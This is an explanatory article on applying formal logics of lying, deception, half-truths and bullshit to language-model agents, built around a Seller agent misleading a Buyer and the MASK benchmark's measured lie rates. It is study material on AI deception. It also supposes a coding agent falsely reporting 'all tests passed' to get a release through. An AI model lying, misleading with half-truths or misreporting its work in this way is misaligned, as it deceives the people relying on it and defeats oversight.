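# Applying symbolic models of lying and deception to language-model agents

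## What the symbolic models assume and what a language-model agent has

Symbolic models of lying and deception define, in logic or as data structures, when a software agent counts as dishonest. Logicians and researchers in multi-agent systems (software in which several agents act and exchange messages) wrote most of them for agents that keep an explicit list of what they hold true. Part of the question of whether such an agent lied can be answered mechanically, by comparing its message with the list.

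A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, chooses the next step and writes the messages. It reports, negotiates and promises in ordinary English, but unlike the agents in symbolic models, it keeps no explicit list of beliefs. Anyone who has to specify and check honesty in these agents can borrow the older symbolic definitions of lying and deception. But most of those definitions contain a term for what the speaker believes, and it is unclear what should fill that term for a language model.

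### A seller, a buyer and four sentences

One small case brings out most of the difficulties. A Seller agent, *a*, has a test report in its context, meaning the text its model can read at that moment. The report gives 12 failures among 400 units, or 3%. The contract allows 2%, which would be 8 units. The Seller writes to a Buyer agent, *b*:

1. "The batch meets the limit."
2. "388 of 400 units passed."
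3. "These units will last ten years."
4. "I will send the full report by Friday 17:00."

The Seller has no data at all on how long the units last.

### Agents with a belief base

A Seller built in the 1990s or 2000s would have had a quite different internal design, probably the belief-desire-intention design, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the tradition of logical reasoning. AgentSpeak is a programming language for such agents, and *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) describes their parts. The agent has a belief base, an explicit and inspectable store of the sentences it holds true, such as `failed(batch7, 12)`. Its goals are either states of the world to bring about or queries to put to the belief base. A programmer usually writes its plans in advance. Each message it sends has a type, called a performative,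 that makes the message's purpose explicit. In KQML, the first practical language for agent communication, *tell* is meant to affect the receiver's beliefs and *achieve* its goals. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, released a close successor to KQML in 2002.

Both languages made sincerity part of what a message means. In the 1994 semantics for KQML that Vieira and colleagues set out, an agent may *tell* something only if it believes it. The later standard, FIPA (2002), gives its basic act of assertion, *inform*, a precondition and an intended effect. With *a* informing *b* that p, they are:

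- precondition: B_a p ∧ ¬B_a(Bif_b p ∨ Uif_b p)
- effect: B_b p

B_a p means "agent *a* believes p". The rest of the precondition excludes cases where *a* thinks that *b* already has a view on p, or at least considers one answer more likely. The speaker intends the effect, but under the standard, whether it occurs depends on the receiver's trust. According to a footnote to the neighbouring act *confirm*, an agent might not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but such cases are outside the specification's scope. So in the standard's terms, a Seller that sent sentence 1 as an *inform* while the failure count was in its belief base would be a faulty implementation rather than a liar.

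*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) quotes an earlier objection that a language with this rule is useless wherever nobody can take sincerity for granted, including in any kind of negotiation.

Another defect of the rule was that nobody could test from outside whether an agent complied with it. Vieira and colleagues give the example of a legacy program wrapped in an agent so that it can communicate in KQML. There is no definition of when the program believes something, so nobody can prove that its *tell* messages obey the precondition. Vieira and colleagues responded by defining belief precisely for AgentSpeak agents, but they concede that the result formally holds only for those agents. Language models have the same problem as the legacy program, since there is no definition of when they believe something.

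### What the three formal families need

Three families of formalism can express dishonesty among agents. They differ a good deal in elegance, but the inputs they require matter more to someone who wants to apply them.

Logics of belief are the most direct symbolic models of lying. BIC logic, the logic of belief, intention and communication in which Sakama and colleagues work, has three operators: B_a p for "*a* believes p", I_a p for "*a* intends p", and C_ab p for "*a* communicates p to *b*". The operators nest, so I_a B_b p reads "*a* intends that *b* believe p". Sincere communication is C_ab p ∧ B_a p, and the various forms of dishonesty combine C_ab p with other formulas. In this logic, *a* believes p when p is true in every possible world, or way things might be, that is compatible with *a*'s beliefs, so belief has no degrees. The logic can derive what follows from B_a p but offers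 no method for finding out whether B_a p holds, so the user has to supply the facts about belief and intention for each sentence at issue.

Argumentation frameworks replace the list of beliefs with a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* gives the example of a failing bank. Argument A is that the bank is near bankruptcy because of its mortgage-backed securities. Argument B, which attacks A, is that the state will save the bank because the finance minister promised to. Argument C, which attacks B, is that the state cannot afford to. Someone who has all three arguments should accept A and C and reject B, and would be lying if they told others to reject A. Someone who has only A reaches the same conclusion about the bank but knows less, since they could not answer B. The framework therefore needs a list of each agent's arguments as input.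 For the Seller, the list would include "12 failures in 400 exceed 2%, so the batch fails" and any reply the Seller has to that, such as a doubt about the testing equipment.

Social commitments can be observed by other agents and do not depend on anyone's mental states. Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, define a commitment as an object with a debtor, a creditor to whom the debtor owes it, a content, an optional condition and a state. It stays active until its content turns out true or false, and then becomes fulfilled or violated. The inputs are the messages, the identities of the parties, and a component, called a notifier, that reports when the content has become true or false. A delivery log and a clock would be enough for sentence 4, but for sentence 3 the notifier might have nothing to report for ten years.

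### What a language-model agent has instead

Engineers mostly no longer require an agent to have mental states. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, treat an agent as a component that contains a language model and can carry out multi-step tasks in a software system.

- The weights, which are the numbers that training fixed. Whatever the model has learned about defect rates or contracts is in there, but not as sentences that anyone can look up.
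- The context window, the text that the model can read at one time: instructions, the test report, the conversation so far. This looks most like a belief base, and it is just as easy to inspect. But a context can hold a true report, a customer's false claim and a made-up example side by side, so a sentence's presence there does not show that the model takes it to be true.
- Sampled text. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the program usually draws from them at random, so the same Seller with the same report may write sentence 1 in one run and admit the failures in the next.
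- Sometimes, visible reasoning: working notes that the model writes before its answer. A line such as "over the limit, but the Buyer need not know" would be striking evidence. The notes are themselves sampled text, though, and may leave out what actually produced the answer.
- Tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for instance to query a database or send a file.
- Logs of messages, calls and times, which the surrounding software keeps.

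*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) treats beliefs as world state and memory, desires as goals and constraints, and intentions as active plans and tool calls. This is sensible engineering advice. In that design the model only proposes beliefs, and the architecture around it adopts or revises them by explicit rules, so the designer regains a belief base, at least for whatever passes through the memory. But the design doesn't guarantee that the model's next message will agree with the memory. If it disagrees, anyone asking what the speaker believed must first decide whether the speaker is the model or the whole system.

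Language-model agents have also largely stopped using typed messages. *G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) reports that natural language is now the default medium between them. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), this saves developers from having to design and share elaborate protocols and vocabularies. Standards still exist, such as the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). The Agentic AI Foundation lists four kinds of object that A2A covers: the agent card, which describes an agent; the task; the message; and the artifact, which a task produces. In the specification that Google published, a message consists of a role, "user" or "agent", and one or more parts holding text, files or data. This definition has no counterpart to *inform*, so it has no message type to which a sincerity condition could be attached. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) similarly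 argues that protocols like A2A standardise a message's envelope but do not manage its meaning.

A2A is also deliberately designed to let agents work together without exposing their internal logic, as Predoaia and colleagues explain. The Buyer therefore sees only four sentences and whatever arrives on Friday. The Seller's operator can also read the context and the logs, but only someone who has the weights can study the model itself. A definition is of little use to someone who can't check it with the access they have, even if it captures the concept well.

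Researchers have tried two ways to recover the types. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes free-form dialogue between language-model agents playing the social-deduction game Among Us and sorts it into the classical categories of speech-act theory, the philosophical account of utterances as actions. Under that scheme, the Seller's first three sentences are representatives, which assert that something is true, and the fourth is a commissive, which commits the speaker to a future action. However, an observer assigns these labels, and the sender never agreed to them.

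Ben Khaled and Monticolo instead make the agents send typed messages again. Their agents share a graph database, and an INFORM message commits the sender to the claim that the data it passes on are in that graph. The receiver can rerun the query to check. In tests on 500 industrial scenarios and 21 real maintenance cases, the protocol cut the volume of text between agents by 73% and raised task accuracy by 34% compared with free-text versions. This is good evidence that typed messages and language models can work together. However, the protocol depends on a shared store that both sides accept. That would suit sentence 2 well enough, but no such store has an entry for how the units will be doing in ten years.

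### Error, lie and deception

On the traditional account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) states it, to lie is to make a believed-false statement to another person with the intention that they believe it to be true. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. Someone who says in good faith that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, when it has none, is mistaken but not lying. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade to mislead his captors, and happens to name the real one. On the traditional account he lied, although what he said was true and he deceived nobody about where his comrade was.

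Deception requires the hearer to form a false belief, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but deceives no one. A speaker can also deceive without lying. Suppose Mary is asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she had a date with him the night before.

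Each of the Seller's sentences tests a different one of these intuitions. Sentence 1 is the candidate for a plain lie because the report contradicts it, but an arithmetic mistake or a misread contract would have produced the same words.

Sentence 2 is true, like Mary's answer, and is a test of whether selecting facts can be dishonest. A true statement chosen so that the hearer draws a false conclusion is usually called a half-truth. Caminada uses "deception" only for this, which is narrower than the ordinary sense. Whether the sentence misleads also depends on the hearer, since a Buyer that knows the contract and can subtract 388 from 400 will not draw the false conclusion.

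The Seller has no basis for sentence 3. Caminada follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in calling such a statement bullshit, a technical term for a statement whose speaker believes neither it nor its negation. Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge (2020), in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, call it bluffing and distinguish it from lying by whether the truth could surprise the speaker. If you say that John is married and have no idea whether he is, neither answer will surprise you, but a liar would be surprised to learn that he is married. It is less clear whether the Seller has no belief either way, since its model has probably seen a lot of text about product lifetimes in training.

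Sentence 4 is a promise to send the report. A Seller could intend to keep it and fail, or not intend to keep it but send the report anyway, and intuitions differ on which Seller is the dishonest one.

Philosophers disagree about whether a lie needs an intention to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of a violent defendant, without wanting anyone to believe it. Many writers call this a lie, but others don't. Here, a lie requires the speaker to intend that the hearer believe the statement, while a knowing falsehood is any statement the speaker believes is false, whatever the speaker intends. The distinction is useful for language models because evidence about belief and evidence about intention may come from quite different sources.

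The traditional account also requires the speaker to believe that the addressee is a person, and it lists robots among those to whom nobody can lie. On a strict reading, nothing the Seller tells the Buyer would count as a lie, because the Buyer is a machine. Some philosophers reject this requirement, and Sakama and colleagues drop it by letting "agent" mean either a human or an artificial agent.

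### Three kinds of definition

A mentalistic definition refers to the speaker's beliefs and intentions. Fornara and Colombetti use the word for the approach behind KQML and the FIPA standard, and it fits BIC logic equally well. Under such a definition, sentence 1 is a lie if the Seller believed the batch was over the limit and wanted the Buyer to think otherwise. This kind of definition is the closest to what people mean by lying, but applying it requires evidence the Buyer cannot get.

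A behavioural definition refers only to patterns in what an agent says and does across situations. A tester might run the Seller a hundred times, with the Buyer asking about the batch in half the runs and the Seller's own quality department asking in the other half. If the Seller tells the department that the batch fails and the Buyer that it passes, the tester can describe that pattern without deciding whether the Seller has a mind. A similar definition from the philosophical literature, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts as lying any behaviour whose function is to give others false information. A single message can't show a pattern, however, so the tester needs to be able to run the agent again under other conditions.

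A commitment-based definition refers to publicly recorded obligations that an agent's words create. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a sale, in which the seller's offer creates a commitment. Once the buyer accepts, the buyer owes the price and the seller owes the goods. Assertions can work the same way, with the speaker answerable for the truth of what it said. Charles Fried, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, holds that an assertion carries an implicit promise that it is true, and that a liar makes and breaks this promise at the same time. Fried still requires the liar to believe the statement false. A purely commitment-based definition drops that requirement, so an honest mistake and a calculated falsehood leave the same entry in the record. To a philosopher of lying, such a definition seems to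 describe something other than lying, though a Buyer with 12 bad units may not care about the difference.

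## Writing the definition of a lie with belief, intention and communication

A mentalistic definition has to specify which beliefs and intentions make a statement a lie. BIC logic does this in one line of symbols, whereas most earlier formulas omitted something. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compared the existing formulas with the conditions in the traditional definition of lying. Caminada's early formula didn't meet them because it contains a speaker and a false belief but no hearer. A formula that Sakama and others published in 2010 was the first to meet them all, and BIC logic keeps it. This is a limited achievement because the formula is a translation of that same definition, but someone writing a specification needs a faithful translation first.

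### Beliefs, intentions and messages as sets of worlds

Let *m* stand for "the batch meets the limit", *r* for "388 of 400 units passed" and *t* for "these units will last ten years". A possible world makes each of these true or false, so there are eight worlds. A Seller that has read the report and the contract can rule out every world where *m* is true or *r* is false. It cannot tell whether *t* is true, so two worlds are left, which differ only in whether the units will last ten years.

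The Seller believes a statement exactly when it is true in all the remaining worlds, so it believes ¬*m* and *r*. It believes neither *t* nor ¬*t*, because *t* is true in one of the two remaining worlds and false in the other.

Intention and communication work the same way. For any sentence σ, I_a σ is true when σ holds in every world compatible with what *a* intends, and C_ab σ is true when σ holds in every world compatible with what *a* has communicated to *b*. Each world has its own lists of compatible worlds, so the operators can nest. For example, B_b B_a *m* is true when the Seller believes *m* in every world compatible with the Buyer's beliefs. Sakama and colleagues count any way of informing someone as communication. Their logic does not represent time, and they assume that the hearer receives a message at the instant the speaker sends it.

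Four axioms, together known as KD45, govern belief. The arrow means "if ... then", and ⊥ is a contradiction.

- K: B_a σ ∧ B_a(σ → τ) → B_a τ. An agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs.
- D: ¬B_a ⊥. An agent's beliefs are consistent, so it never believes both σ and ¬σ.
- 4: B_a σ → B_a B_a σ. If an agent believes something, it believes that it does.
- 5: ¬B_a σ → B_a ¬B_a σ. If an agent lacks a belief, it believes that it lacks it.

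A further rule makes every agent believe every theorem of the logic. The logic lacks the axiom B_a σ → σ, which a logic of knowledge would have, so agents can be wrong about the world, though not about themselves. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, a 2026 paper on recording who holds which statement, describes KD45 as the standard account of idealised belief. These laws are indeed idealisations, and whether a language model obeys any of them is an empirical question.

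Axiom K can rule out an arithmetic slip as an innocent explanation for sentence 1, "The batch meets the limit." Suppose the Seller believes that 12 of 400 units failed and that the limit is 2%, and the modeller has built the arithmetic in as a law. By axiom K, the Seller then believes that the batch fails. A misread contract could still explain the sentence innocently, because the Seller would then lack one of the premises. Logicians call the defect that rules out the slip logical omniscience. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation but do not fix it.

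Intention and communication obey only K and D. K implies that someone who communicates a sentence also communicates everything that follows from it. D implies that nobody communicates both σ and ¬σ to the same hearer. BIC logic therefore cannot describe a Seller that writes that the batch passes and, three lines later in the same message, that it fails.

Six bridge axioms connect the operators. Four of them make an agent's beliefs about its own intentions and messages complete and correct:

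- I_a σ → B_a I_a σ, and ¬I_a σ → B_a ¬I_a σ
- C_ab σ → B_a C_ab σ, and ¬C_ab σ → B_a ¬C_ab σ

The last two, C_ab σ → I_a C_ab σ and ¬C_ab σ → I_a ¬C_ab σ, connect messages to intentions. An agent intends to say everything it says, and it also intends every omission. The second is a very strong assumption. For example, a Seller that never mentions the colour of the packaging counts as having intended not to mention it.

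### Sincere statements and lies

With these parts the definitions are short. Sincere communication, C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ, becomes intentional sincere communication with the addition of I_a B_b σ. A lie changes the middle part:

LIE_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

Read aloud, *a* tells *b* that σ, believes that σ is false, and intends that *b* believe σ.

In BIC logic, an agent that lies believes that it is lying. If the formula is true, *a* believes each of its three parts, the first and third by the bridge axioms and the second by axiom 4. Believing all three parts implies believing their conjunction, so *a* believes the whole formula. This gives a tester some hope, because an agent of this kind could in principle report its own lies.

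The definition misses one sort of case. An FBI agent is working undercover in a criminal organisation, and the boss has found out. The boss tells the agent that there are no informants in the organisation. He can't intend the agent to believe that, since the agent *is* the informant. What he wants is for the agent to think that he believes it. Sakama and colleagues call this a lie about truthfulness:

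C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b B_a σ

Only the last part, that *a* intends *b* to believe that *a* believes σ, is new. Heidenreich counted this intention as a flaw in a 2003 formula by Barry O'Neill because it isn't the one the traditional definition requires. That seems too strict, since a Seller that knows the Buyer has its own copy of the test report can still write sentence 1 to appear honestly mistaken.

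Liars usually want something beyond the belief itself. A lie with an objective φ has five parts:

I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → φ) ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ C_ab σ

Under this formula, *a* intends that *b* believe φ, doesn't think that *b* believes φ yet, thinks that *b* takes σ to imply φ, believes σ is false, and says σ. This pattern fits a salesperson who believes that a product is poor but tells a customer that it is good so that the customer will decide to buy. The formula does not include I_a B_b σ, so *a* need not intend that *b* believe σ itself. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She may not care whether the caller believes her about the stove, as long as the caller believes that she can't talk.

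### Lies that happen to be true

None of these formulas has a condition on whether σ is true. Because beliefs can be false, B_a ¬σ is compatible with σ, and a speaker can satisfy every part of the definition while saying something true, as Sartre's prisoner did. If the Seller's test equipment was faulty and only five units were defective, sentence 1 would be a lie even though it was true.

The idea that we judge a liar by his own mind and not by the facts is at least as old as Augustine. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, quotes a passage from about AD 395 in which he states it. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, by Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), sorts statements by whether the speaker believes them and whether they are true, and calls a dishonest but true statement an "erroneous lie".

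Some philosophers think that a statement must be false to be a lie. Thomas Carson describes two friends whose fishing lines have crossed, so that each is wrong about which fish he caught. One tells his father that he caught a very big fish, believing that he caught the small one. He did catch the big one, so Carson thinks he only tried to lie. Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, reviews how ordinary speakers judge such cases. In a 1981 study, most participants said that a girl lied when she claimed to be sick to avoid a test, although she turned out to be coming down with measles. In 2015, Turri and Turri asked plainly whether the speaker in a similar case had lied, and over 80% said yes. When they instead offered two descriptions, that the speaker "actually did lie" or that he "only thinks he lied", 90% chose the second. A year later, Wiegmann and colleagues added to both options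 that the statement had turned out to be true, and a clear majority called it a lie.

Intuitions that change when a few words change are weak evidence for either side, though Viebahn reasonably reads the last result as favouring Augustine. Someone checking software agents has a better reason to side with Augustine. A Seller that says something it believes is false, but is right by luck, will probably do the same next time and be wrong.

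In their own logic, van Ditmarsch and colleagues replace the condition "the speaker believes that *p* is false" with "*p* is false". This works because their speaker stands outside the model and is never wrong. A tester who compares an agent's statements with an answer key makes the same replacement, but the agent is often wrong. The tester will therefore record honest errors as lies and miss lies that happen to be true.

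### Bullshit, silence and half-truths

In symbols, bullshit is C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ. The formula requires no intention. Sakama and colleagues imagine a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends stocks without knowing whether they are a good buy. The consultant wants the advice to sound expert but doesn't mind whether the client agrees with it. A salesperson on commission who praises an unfamiliar product, however, wants the customer to believe the praise. This second case is intentional bullshit, which is defined by adding I_a B_b σ to the formula.

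In BIC logic, an agent cannot bullshit about its own beliefs. If it lacks the belief that it believes σ, then by axiom 4 it doesn't believe σ, and by axiom 5 it believes that it doesn't. It therefore always has a view on whether it believes σ. The statement "I am confident that the batch passes" can be sincere or knowingly false, but the agent can't make it without a view on whether it is true. This describes chatbots poorly, because they can declare confidence without having such a view.

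The second is that several pieces of bullshit can together make a lie. Suppose the Seller has no idea why the 12 units failed, but says in one sentence that a bad solder supply was the only cause and in another that a miscalibrated tester was. It neither believes nor disbelieves either explanation, but it does believe that they can't both be right, so it believes their conjunction is false. If it wants the Buyer to accept both, the conjunction satisfies the definition of a lie. Joining one lie to any number of intentional sincere statements also makes the whole conjunction a lie. Judging a long message as a whole therefore doesn't show which of its sentences, if any, are lies, so a checker should judge each sentence first and then the sentences in combination.

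Withholding information is defined as ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ, meaning that *a* does not tell *b* that σ, believes σ, and intends that *b* not believe it. This definition covers both a job applicant who keeps quiet about a criminal record and a householder who won't tell a burglar where the valuables are. The two cases differ in whether the hearer was entitled to the information. Sakama and colleagues say that their logic cannot express expectation, promise or obligation, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, it is little help in analysing the Seller's fourth sentence, the promise to send the report by Friday.

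An agent that lies about σ always withholds ¬σ as well, because an agent that communicates σ does not communicate ¬σ (by axiom D for communication), and an agent that intends *b* to believe σ also intends *b* not to believe ¬σ.

The half-truth has the longest definition. With σ for what *a* says and δ for the conclusion that *a* wants *b* to draw, it is:

C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → δ) ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ

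The first three parts are an intentional sincere communication of σ. In the remaining parts, *a* does not think *b* already believes δ, thinks *b* takes σ to imply δ, believes δ is false but doesn't say so, and intends *b* to believe δ. In the original example, John wants to marry Mary and truthfully tells her that he has a permanent job. He expects her to conclude that his income is stable, but he knows his employer is nearly bankrupt and doesn't mention it.

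Sakama and colleagues rank these forms of dishonesty from mildest to worst as half-truths, withholding information, bullshit and lying, and recommend that agents use the mildest one that works. This recommendation is not a theorem of the logic, so agents need not follow it. If an agent did follow it, catching the agent in a half-truth would not be evidence that it also lies.

### Why there are only three cases

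Suppose that *a* says σ to *b* and intends *b* to believe it. Sakama and colleagues prove that the statement must then be sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit. In symbols, C_ab σ ∧ I_a B_b σ is equivalent to the disjunction of the three definitions. The proof goes by cases:

1. Either *a* believes σ or *a* does not. If *a* does, all the parts of an intentional sincere communication are present.
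2. If *a* does not believe σ, either *a* believes ¬σ or *a* does not. If *a* does, all the parts of a lie are present.
3. If *a* believes neither, all the parts of intentional bullshit are present.
4. In the other direction, each of the three definitions contains both C_ab σ and I_a B_b σ, so any one of them implies the starting assumption.

This result uses very little of the logic. The cases come from the fact that an agent either believes a given statement or doesn't, which holds however muddled the agent is. Axiom D is needed only to keep the classes from overlapping, since an agent that believed both σ and ¬σ would be sincere and lying at once. Of everything in BIC logic, this result therefore has perhaps the best chance of holding for language models. If the intention condition I_a B_b σ is removed throughout, the same argument still sorts every statement into sincere communication,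 knowing falsehood and bullshit.

The result has two limits in practice. First, a half-truth counts as sincere, so an agent could pass a sincerity check on every sentence and still mislead its hearer. Second, ¬B_a σ means that the agent lacks the belief, so a tester who records it whenever a test fails to detect the belief will put failed measurements in the bullshit class.

### The Seller's first three sentences

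We assume for now that someone has supplied a complete and correct list of the Seller's beliefs and intentions. The Seller believes the report, knows the contract, and has no view about lifetimes. It wants the Buyer to believe each sentence and to think the batch is acceptable.

Sentence 1 is then a lie, because the Seller says *m*, believes ¬*m*, and intends the Buyer to believe *m*. The Seller also withholds the fact that the batch fails.

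Sentence 2, "388 of 400 units passed", is true, and the Seller believes it. Whether it is a half-truth depends on what the Seller thinks about the Buyer. If the Seller expects the Buyer to hear a high number and conclude that the batch meets the limit, every part of the definition can hold. If the Seller thinks that the Buyer knows the 2% limit and will do the subtraction, then B_a B_b(*r* → *m*) is false and the sentence is merely sincere.

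This classification is fragile in two ways. If a modeller writes the contract limit and the arithmetic into the logic as laws, ¬*m* follows from *r*. By axiom K for communication, the Seller has then *told* the Buyer that the batch fails just by giving the number, so the half-truth disappears. To keep it, the modeller must treat the limit as an ordinary fact that a Buyer might not know. The order of the sentences also matters, because the definition requires that the Seller not already think that the Buyer believes *m*. If the Seller sends sentence 1 first and assumes that the Buyer now believes *m*, sentence 2 no longer qualifies, although it supports the same false belief. A checker should therefore drop that part of the definition, or apply it to the situation before the Seller sends any of the message.

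Sentence 3, "These units will last ten years", is intentional bullshit, since the Seller believes neither *t* nor ¬*t* and wants the Buyer to believe *t*. This classification depends more than the others on treating belief as all-or-nothing. A Seller that thought the units were unlikely to last ten years, but didn't rule it out, would get the same label as one that had no idea how long they would last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carson's definition of lying covers false statements that the speaker thinks are probably false or simply doesn't believe, so either Seller would be lying under that definition if the sentence turned out to be false.

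### Whether a lie needs an intention to deceive

Philosophers argue most about the third part of the definition, I_a B_b σ. The usual counterexamples are the frightened witness and the cheating student. In the second, a dean has conclusive proof that a student cheated, but punishes only those who confess. The student knows this and says "I did not cheat." Both know that the statement is false, and each knows that the other knows. The statement looks like a lie, yet the student can hardly intend the dean to believe it.

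One of the two main replies is that the student isn't asserting anything, only acting as if he were. The other, from Jennifer Lackey, is that the student is being deceptive after all, because he conceals the admission that the dean needs. Viebahn answers the first by pointing out that the dean could sensibly ask "Are you sure you didn't cheat?", which would be out of place if the student had asserted nothing. Against the second, Viebahn notes that concealing something is not the same as intending someone to believe σ, and cites a case in which the speaker conceals nothing from the hearer. Pinocchio knows that a murderer is hiding in his house but tells the police that the man isn't there, because he knows that they will see his nose grow and wants them to realize the truth.

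Surveys partly support the critics of the intention requirement. Nearly everyone calls the witness and the student liars. But participants in two studies also thought that speakers of this kind intend to deceive, so such cases are poor evidence that someone can lie without that intention. Pinocchio is better evidence because a clear majority said that he lied and that he did not intend to deceive the police. The requirement still has defenders. *Bald-faced lying to institutions*, a 2024 reply to one of them, argues that people who tell undisguised lies to an institution want to manipulate it rather than deceive anyone.

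That last kind of case is the most likely to come up with software. A coding agent might enter "all tests passed" in a form, believing it false, because the release script won't run otherwise. The agent doesn't intend to make anyone believe the statement. BIC logic has no name for such a statement, which is not sincere, not bullshit and, without that intention, not a lie. The three-way result with intention doesn't cover it either.

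Some recent work leaves intention out. Icard and colleagues use disagreement between a statement and the speaker's beliefs as a stand-in for dishonest intent. *Telling FIBS*, a 2026 study of detecting falsehoods in language models, looks only for statements that a model believes false, and deliberately excludes deceptive intent and misleading truths. The tester then doesn't have to measure intention, which is difficult, but this approach also gives up sentence 2. Without intention, the definition also needs another way to keep fiction and jokes from counting as lies. Carson requires the speaker to guarantee that the statement is true, and others require a genuine assertion.

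A specification can avoid settling the dispute by recording the third part of the formula separately from the first two, which together define a knowing falsehood.

### What each definition asks of the speaker

A researcher can fill in the first column below from a message log after deciding what each sentence asserts. The other columns concern the speaker's mind, so for a language model each entry has to be measured. Every row involves the speaker's belief about the subject: the speaker may believe σ, ¬σ or neither. Only the half-truth and the lie with an objective also require the speaker's beliefs about the hearer.

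| Definition | What the speaker says | What it believes about the subject | What it intends the hearer to believe | What it believes about the hearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere communication | σ | σ | nothing required; σ if intentional | nothing required |
| Knowing falsehood | σ | ¬σ | nothing required | nothing required |
| Lie | σ | ¬σ | σ | nothing required |
| Lie about truthfulness | σ | ¬σ | that the speaker believes σ | nothing required |
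| Lie with objective φ | σ | ¬σ | φ | takes σ to imply φ; not thought to believe φ yet |
| Bullshit | σ | neither σ nor ¬σ | nothing required; σ if intentional | nothing required |
| Withholding | not σ | σ | not σ (to lack the belief) | nothing required |
| Half-truth leading to δ | σ, but not ¬δ | σ and ¬δ | σ and δ | takes σ to imply δ; not thought to believe δ yet |

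## Estimating what a model believes from its answers and choices

To call the Seller's first sentence, "The batch meets the limit", a lie, we need a value for B, that is, whether the Seller believed that the batch fails. The easiest evidence to get is the model's other behaviour, such as its answers to other questions and its choices when something depends on the answer. A tester can ask the same question again without the incentive to mislead, or ask it in many forms and estimate the degree of belief that best explains all the answers. Researchers also need such an estimate when they train probes (small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations) or have models debate against their own beliefs.

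### Asking again without the incentive

The simplest check on sentence 1, called neutral elicitation, is to ask the same model in a fresh conversation whether the batch meets the limit, giving it the test report and the contract but no instruction to sell anything. If it answers no, a misreading becomes a much less likely explanation for what it told the Buyer.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the comparison into a test that works on any model that accepts text. They wrote 1,500 cases and published 1,000 of them. Each case contains a proposition with a gap in it, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%", and the true value, here 11.4%. It also contains a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to say something false, and usually a set of neutral questions. The test then runs as follows:

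1. The model answers the pressure prompt once.
2. Without the pressure, the model answers a direct question about the proposition three times. If the answers differ, the testers record "no belief".
3. For yes/no propositions, the model also answers two related questions. If these answers don't fit the direct one, the testers again record "no belief".
4. A second language model reads each response and notes which value of the proposition it asserts, if any. "Some people say" counts as asserting nothing.
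5. A program compares the value asserted under pressure with the value asserted without it. If they differ, the response is a lie. If they match, it is honest. An evasive response, or one from a model with no belief, is neither.

This comparison does not use the true value. Ren and colleagues use it only for a separate accuracy score, so a model can be honest but wrong. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, defining the probability of lying as one minus the probability of a correct answer when the model has an incentive to lie. Like any comparison with an answer key, this measure is reliable only for questions that the model almost always answers correctly when it has no incentive to lie.

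The models of early 2025 often lied. Grok 2 did so in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest share of plainly honest answers, at 47.6%. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once in 63.0% of cases, so a tester who runs the Seller only once will miss many lies.

Two checks suggest that these figures measure roughly what they should. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether each of its answers to the pressure prompts had been true. Its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This second check is not independent of the benchmark, since both rely on the model being candid when it is not under pressure.

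Ren and colleagues adopt the traditional definition of lying, but MASK checks only the model's belief and not its intention, which they build into the scenarios. In the terms used here, MASK therefore detects knowing falsehoods.

It also handles cases like the Seller's in a way that a tester shouldn't copy. In one type of case, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. These cases include no neutral questions, because the facts are already in the context. But the Seller's report doesn't state that the batch fails. The model has to divide 12 by 400 and compare the result with the contract, and it could get that wrong, so the tester should ask it a neutral question about whether the batch fails.

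### Reading the scores

The headline honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model can score well by evading questions or having no consistent beliefs. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of cases, so it scored 86.9%, compared with 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Llama was plainly honest in only 13.9% of cases. In the remaining 73%, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict.

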